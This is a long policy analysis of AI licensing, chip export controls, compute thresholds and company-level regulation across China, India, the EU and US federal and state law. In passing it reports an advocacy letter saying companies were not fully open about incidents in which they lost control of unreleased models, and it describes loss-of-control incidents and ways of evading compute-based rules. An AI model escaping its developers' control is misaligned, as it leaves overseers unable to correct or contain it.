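Mark and Scher see administrative law as a bigger obstacle to a model license. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize major new regulation, so an agency probably couldn't create a license under an old statute. Even with a new law, the agency would usually have to propose each rule, collect comments and answer them. Developers might release several generations of models before it finished.

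### China's license for public chatbots

China has had what amounts to an AI license since August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The law calls this a filing, but officials test the model and can keep it off the market. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, when the first group of companies got clearance.

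The system handles a lot of applications. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services. They accepted 238 of those in 2024 alone, about one every working day. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025.

Chinese officials can work at this pace partly because they have specific criteria to measure against. A 2024 technical standard requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy. In a test of at least 1,000 questions, 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should.

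These numbers show that a government can license hundreds of models if it tests for something narrow enough. But much of the test concerns political content, and an American agency couldn't constitutionally use that part. The score is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use, so they don't prevent a company from publishing weights for the rest of the world to download.

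### India's two-week experiment

India tried to introduce a permission requirement with almost no preparation. In February 2024, Google's Gemini angered government ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On March 1, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users.

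The advisory didn't explain what counted as under-tested, how to apply or what evidence to send, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to demand permission. Start-up founders protested, and within days a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. The episode is weak evidence of how a well-designed license would fare, because India had neither a definition of who needed permission nor a way to grant it.

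### The American voluntary framework

The United States has chosen a voluntary system for now. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days from June 2 to set it up. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let operators of important systems, such as banks and utilities, fix their weaknesses first.

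Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is a short time to search for unknown dangers, but companies are more likely to volunteer for a short delay. The order doesn't let officials refuse a release, so it doesn't create a license. It has a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, but the clause limits only how people may read that part of the order, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

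The order leaves a lot to officials' discretion. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision on which models are covered. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and companies that don't get it may suspect favoritism. The tests also cover only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework.

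Outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework has worked since the August 1 deadline, because the tests are classified and the order lets developers' dealings with the government stay confidential. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups acknowledged progress on voluntary agreements but complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, including checks before a company uses a model internally. The letter is advocacy and doesn't examine the framework's results, but it identifies a real limit, which is that the companies that most need outside scrutiny can decline it.

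### The Senate's power to block a release

That September, senators were negotiating over something closer to a license. According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), the government would be able to block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

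If officials do nothing, a company that needs a license has to wait, while a company subject only to a power to block can go ahead. American drug law once gave officials only a power to block. Salvador recounts that the 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress then changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

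The drug case shows the danger of relying on one stubborn reviewer, but a power to block has advantages for AI. Harmless models wouldn't get stuck in a queue, and the agency could spend its time on the few that worried it. The power would be of little use, however, unless developers had to notify the government and hand over each model for testing early enough for the agency to act.

The senators disagreed over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democratic negotiator, wanted developers to work with government experts to test models, and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to do it. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which the advocacy groups opposed. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing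 for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by September 29. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. The negotiators had not published a bill by mid-September, so it is unclear how much evidence the government would need to block a model or how quickly it would have to decide.

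### One frontier company and one small group

Two hypothetical developers are subject to the same licensing law. The first is an American company that spends $400 million to train a new model and sells access to it. The second is a group of six people who spend $350,000 on further training for an open-weight model and then publish the result.

| What a license needs | The frontier company | The small group |
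|---|---|---|
| Identify the applicant | Easy: investors, landlords and chip suppliers all know it | Hard until it publishes, and it may use a false name |
| Find the object or site | Easy for data centers, harder for a stolen copy of the weights | A month on about 120 rented chips, then a file on many computers |
| Judge evidence in advance | Security and planned compute before training, abilities mostly afterward | Possible, but only if the group submits the model |
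| Impose a sanction that hurts | Lost sales and idle hardware | Fines or prison for anyone it can find, but no recall |

A license would probably hold for the frontier company, which has too much to lose to ignore the law openly. The license's weakest point is the evidence, which better tests could improve. The company would be more tempted to cheat on internal use, because no customer would see it, so the regulator would need people inside the company who were willing to talk.

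The regulator can't reach the small group unless the group chooses to come forward. Lowering the compute threshold to include it would also bring in a huge number of students, researchers and businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. A general license could cover them all on condition that they don't remove safeguards from a dangerous model, but a group that intended to remove them would ignore the condition.

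Officials have more influence over the model the group started with. Its original developer was probably a large company with a known address, and if that company is American, it would need a license to publish the weights. The test for that license should measure what the model can do without its safeguards, on the assumption that someone will spend $200 to remove them.

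## Controlling chips, cloud services and data centers

The six people in that example would still need to get chips, most likely from a cloud company with a building, a power contract and payment records. A rule covering chips or the businesses that rent them out might therefore reach developers who would never apply for a license.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

Of the inputs to AI, compute most resembles a controlled material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons: large concentrations of chips can be detected, people can be denied access to them, their computing power can be measured, and a small number of companies dominate the supply chain.

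1. It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of power. Only about 140 data centers in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
2. It is excludable. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can use it forever, but someone who wants to use a chip has to buy or rent it, and the owner can unplug it.
3. It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each can do per second.
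4. Few companies make it.

| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | One: ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Factories that make the most advanced chips for other companies | TSMC, in Taiwan, with about 90 percent in 2020, and Samsung with the rest |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
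| Design of graphics chips for data centers | Nvidia, with more than 90 percent |
| Ownership of the finished chips | Five companies, with about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |

The figure for Nvidia's share dates from 2023 or earlier and leaves out chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's. Chinese factories have also made fairly advanced chips with older machines, though less efficiently.

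The best point in the supply chain to regulate depends on what officials want to know. ASML's lithography machines are the size of a bus and need its engineers to maintain them, so ASML knows where they all are. But it doesn't know who uses the chips made with them or what models those users train. A cloud company knows its customers, but there are many more cloud companies than makers of lithography machines. Officials also can't predict harm from the number of chips the way they can predict carbon emissions from the amount of fuel, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

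Controlling compute also works much better for regulating how models are trained than how they are used. Sastry and colleagues point out that running one copy of a finished model takes so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find all the computers doing it.

### Export licenses and smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most capable AI chips to China. It is a license in the full sense because officials can refuse it, but it covers the chips and not the AI models.

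The original rule restricted chips based on their speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China until the government tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Software companies had similarly complied with export rules in the 1990s by selling weaker, 40-bit encryption abroad.

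The policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to chip sales worldwide and to the weights of certain models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and in November 2026 formally rescinded most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

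Congress may soon make the China controls stricter. Nvidia can still sell H200 chips to China case by case, but a bill described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) would ban sales of its newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. Lawmakers have attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and the House was expected to vote within days. The text also includes the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but it would still block several important tools that China can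 buy now.

Chips are far easier to smuggle than reactor parts. A server holding eight H100s is about the size of a large suitcase and worth roughly a quarter of a million dollars. In December 2025, federal prosecutors announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a made-up company.

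In a much larger case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a story from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At the per-chip price of a large cluster, that sum would buy roughly 50,000 to 83,000 chips.

Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who get caught, and estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If the central figure is right, the smuggled chips made up less than 1 percent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. But 140,000 H100s in one place could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than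 a month. Export controls can therefore limit how much AI a country can build and run, yet still fail to stop a determined company from training one very large model.

### Checking where a chip is

An export license specifies where a chip should go, but officials have few ways to check that it stayed there. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Congress considered for the defense package, would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from the company holding the chips, and "pings".

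A ping uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that its maker built in. No signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometers per second, so

*distance ≤ round-trip time × 300,000 km/s ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. He would have to extract the key from the chip and answer from a computer in Singapore to fake the chip's location.

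A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so loss of contact has to count as a reason to investigate. That would produce false alarms, because chips break and some legitimate owners keep their computers offline.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Some supporters also have an interest in the act, since three companies that urged Congress to pass it develop location tracking themselves.

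Inspections are simpler but easy to get wrong. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 because it called for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. The Commerce Department could also choose from several methods other than audits, and it had a year to impose any of them. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors also rely on short-notice visits to prevent this kind of concealment.

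The text released in December includes new duties for businesses to track their chips. Tracking may reduce sales abroad, since foreign buyers may not want hardware that sends information to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold in China had a tracking function or could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had either capability.

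### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company doesn't have to smuggle chips if it can use them remotely through a data center in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule targets the rental of computing power indirectly, by licensing chip exports. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

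"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months. A Chinese company could thus train a model of that size abroad without exceeding the threshold, though slowly.

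A company in a hurry might rent 700 chips from each of several cloud companies. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centers, which share work as a single system, but unrelated cloud companies may not know they share a customer. An exporter also may not know who owns the firm that signed the rental contract. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want the records of an investigation in Singapore to find out whether officials mishandled evidence that chips had been diverted.

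Cloud companies could adopt the "know your customer" checks that banks use to identify hidden owners. They would verify a customer's identity and ultimate owner, at least for orders above a certain size. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later, before the department had finished the rule. The December defense bill would make the department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which would regulate the rentals more directly.

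Even a cloud company that knows who its customer is can't easily tell what the customer is doing. It can measure how many chips are busy, for how long, and how much data passes between them. A large training run usually keeps every chip busy and the connections between them full for weeks. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the working day, but so does demand for many other services. A big scientific simulation can also look like training, so Koonin's point about weather forecasts is partly right. To be certain, the company would have to read the customer's code and data. A hospital or a bank would object, and so would any AI developer that rented chips from a competitor.

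Sastry and colleagues discuss ways around this, such as monitoring that reports the type of work without revealing its contents. They also consider chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, so that customers could run existing models but not train large new ones. Most of these ideas still need basic research, and the co-authors disagree about which would be desirable.

### Training thresholds in law

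Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with more duties for companies that earn over $500 million a year |
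| President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans and test results to the Commerce Department |

None of these is a license, because developers don't need permission to train or release a model. The European duty to notify is a form of registration that carries other duties. No federal law in the United States now has a training threshold, and the voluntary framework the White House set up in 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities.

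Officials can use a threshold as a simple first filter to decide whom to ask about danger, but it does not measure danger.

Better training methods let developers build capable models that fall below a computing-power threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computing power set by the European threshold, and the model still came close to the best American ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable abilities, but officials have to notice the model and justify designating it. Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

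Developers can also make a model considerably more capable by using more compute when people use it, which doesn't count as training. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 37 billion active parameters, like V3, does about 74 billion per token. A 500-token answer then takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model writes 10 million tokens to try many approaches to a hard problem, it uses 20,000 times as much.

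Officials could watch for both problems by testing models above and below the threshold. If several models below it do as well on dangerous tasks as models above it, the threshold is out of date.

### Permits, power lines and satellite photographs

A large data center is ordinary infrastructure. Its owner needs zoning approval, a grid connection and usually an air permit for backup generators or gas turbines, and local officials can refuse any of them. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

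Nobody can hide a site the size of Colossus 2, which has enough power for more than 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the power of data centers by identifying cooling equipment in satellite photographs and reading permit applications. Photographs taken months apart also show how fast construction is going. The local utility has to plan for the load years ahead and then meters it, although sites that generate their own power avoid some of this planning and metering.

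None of these records shows what the chips are computing. Half a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week and spend the rest of the year processing customers' queries, and the building would look the same from above. Power use provides a small clue. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3, thousands of chips would pause or start together, which could change its power use by tens of megawatts at once. Batteries or filler computations can smooth out these swings, and utilities want developers to smooth them out because sudden changes in load can damage equipment.

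The Memphis sites also show that infrastructure permits don't always keep a data center from operating. The company, then called xAI, built the first Colossus in about four months in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. It said temporary turbines didn't need them. In April 2025 an environmental group used thermal images to show that 33 turbines were running. The county granted a permit for 15 that July, after the site had been operating for months.

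Some places have temporarily halted new data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site. Singapore approved almost no new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their power use, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Singapore's moratorium relieved its grid but did little to reduce computing in the region.

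Local data center permits cover noise, water, air and electricity. A zoning board has neither the authority to ask whether a model can design a pathogen nor the staff to judge the answer. A national regulator would probably find the list of sites the most useful part of these permits. It might also adopt the grid operators' authority to switch off large users. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. The same equipment would work in other emergencies, but the law doesn't provide for that use.

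### How far chips resemble uranium

AI Frontiers argues that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which needs something that its members control and nobody else can get, and that AI has no equivalent. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China. The dominance of a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. And if free models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, few of them will need many restricted chips.

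Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines. By that measure, access to chips is easier to restrict than access to nuclear equipment. But they concede that border guards can't detect chips with a Geiger counter, because chips aren't radioactive. They also concede that publishing a model's weights gives everyone the result of the training without the chips, whereas someone with published nuclear secrets still has to get the material, which is the hard part of making a bomb.

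The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time, but better training methods make a fixed stock of chips more dangerous every year. However, plutonium stays usable for centuries, while a smuggled chip falls behind the newest ones in a few years. A country that relies on smuggled chips to keep up with the leaders has to smuggle continuously, which gives investigators more chances to catch the smugglers.

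AI Frontiers is right that chip controls can't restrict a capability permanently. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect better hardware and methods to erode the controls, and they want governments to use the delay to prepare defenses. The disagreement is about whether a delay of a few years justifies the burden of the controls. A delay seems to be worth a lot for AI capabilities that could help people build biological weapons, and nothing for everyday business uses.

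### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods, has worked out what permanent control would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

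Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, because nobody can recall their weights. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

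To enforce this, the coalition would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors could visit. Owners would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of those chips.

The number 16 is based on how long training takes. At 50 percent utilization and with low-precision arithmetic, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many chips, so the treaty would not affect most hobbyists.

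Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. The judgments in the last column are from Scher and colleagues. The power figures are based on an assumed 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the same as in a large cluster, and the prices are based on an assumed $31,250 per chip.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Price of the chips | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–180 MW | $3.1 billion | Easy |
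| 10,000 | 13–18 MW | $310 million | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3–1.8 MW | $31 million | Unclear |
| 100 | 130–180 kW | $3.1 million | Probably quite difficult |
| 16 | 21–29 kW | $500,000 | Likely to be challenging |

Sixteen H100s use about as much power as two or three home chargers for electric cars. Satellites and grid records can't reveal a cluster that small, so governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, informants and police searches. Scher and colleagues would like chips whose activity could be verified remotely, which would make many inspections unnecessary, but they think secure versions are two to five years away.

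Better training methods would soon make even this limit too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, or roughly one high-end gaming chip. The team that built s1 by distillation would have stayed within both the cluster limit and the training thresholds from the start.

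Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed treaty would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, and would monitor those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. In the United States, the research ban would face a First Amendment challenge.

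## Regulating the AI company: disclosure, examiners and liability

Supervising the few companies at the frontier is a much smaller job than enforcing a limit of 16 chips, which would mean searching for thousands of small clusters. These companies have addresses, executives and revenue, and they stay in business while their models change every few months. A law can set rules for how such a company guards its secrets, tests its work and reports accidents, whichever model it is training.

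### The case for regulating companies

Lawyers call this entity-based regulation, because the duties attach to a business instead of a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should be the main form of regulation for frontier AI. Ball has since worked for the White House and then for OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

Much of the case for regulating AI companies rests on the problems with regulating models instead. A law that applies to models must specify which ones it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute to do so. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and math. Yet SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

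Training compute is also getting harder to define. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ on generating text for the model to learn from. The model is over the threshold only if the law counts the second figure. Lawmakers would have to settle the same question for runs that crash and restart, for experiments that fail, and for models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that different states would answer them differently and developers would try to stay just below the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

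Some risks don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each too small for the law to cover. It might also let a capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology work with a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan group AI developers with banks rather than drug makers, because a widely used model needs constant defense against new attacks. Officials can judge a drug as a product, since its manufacturer doesn't usually do anything to make it more dangerous after it ships. But a bank can make a safe product risky overnight through bad management, so officials watch the bank itself.

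Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. Spending is easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts. The list of big spenders also changes more slowly than the list of big models.

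### Developers below the line

The biggest weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that it excludes smaller companies. They consider this a strength because it spares startups the paperwork and lets a small agency concentrate on the developers that matter most.

Z.ai and MiniMax, two of the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models, each spent less than $250 million on a year's research and training compute. Adding salaries probably wouldn't bring either company to the law's $1 billion threshold. An American company with the same budget could publish weights only months behind the frontier without triggering the law. The six people who spend $350,000 adapting someone else's model would be spending less than a two-thousandth of the threshold.

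A spending trigger therefore covers the companies likely to discover a dangerous ability, but misses many of those that could spread it a year or two later. Lowering the trigger to $100 million would cover more of these later companies, but also many businesses whose models pose no unusual danger. A law could instead combine tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss using a feature of a model to decide which companies are covered, then regulating all of those companies' risky activities.

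### A register of models

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) starts from a different problem: officials don't know enough to write good rules. Companies keep much of what is known about frontier models secret. In 2023 Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a national register with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly.

A developer would have to register its most advanced models before offering them in the country. It would tell the government how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. The developer wouldn't have to pass any test to register. Officials would set the threshold for registration at the point where their knowledge of models ends, which in 2023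 was just above GPT-4.

The proposal would enforce registration by penalizing businesses that buy access to a model without checking that it is registered. Employers have a similar duty to check that new workers have permission to work. A foreign developer would need to register to reach American business customers, even if it had no office in the country. Officials could also suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time a business sends it a request.

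If officials can suspend registrations, a register comes close to a revocable license that everyone receives automatically. It would need some of the same safeguards, including a clear standard for suspension and a right to appeal. Suspension would also do little about weights that people have already downloaded. A criminal running them on a rented server would not check the register, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check it for a model that it runs only internally.

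### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that cross its compute threshold and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and protect its weights. About every three months, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

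Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold have fewer duties. They must publish a report with each new model that covers its intended uses and restrictions. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

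Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a related law, SB 315. As of August 2026, California, New York and Illinois were the only states with such statutes, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

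| Law | Deadline to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
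| FRONTIER Act (proposed US law) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the state penalties alone won't deter it. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. In California, bad publicity may matter more than the penalties, because customers, journalists and courts can point to the specific published promises a company has broken.

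*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims. The report says California still has to make several choices well, such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports deserve attention first. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

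Checking compliance is the hard part, because a company whose main obligation is to keep its own promises is legally safest if it promises little. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. California can fix this only by insisting on details, and officials need enough expertise to know which ones are missing.

### How the European duties differ

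The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, though many open-weight models are exempt from this requirement.

A provider whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold also has safety duties, including securing the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to give the European Commission its safety framework and a report on each model. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

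These rules resemble California's, but the Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine the provider. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

### The House bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It runs to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require large frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and to report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the center would get $100 million a year from 2027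 to 2029. The center's own standards would be voluntary, according to a summary from Obernolte's office.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. The new federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after the same period unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

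Obernolte followed it in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each model, report incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register |
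| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

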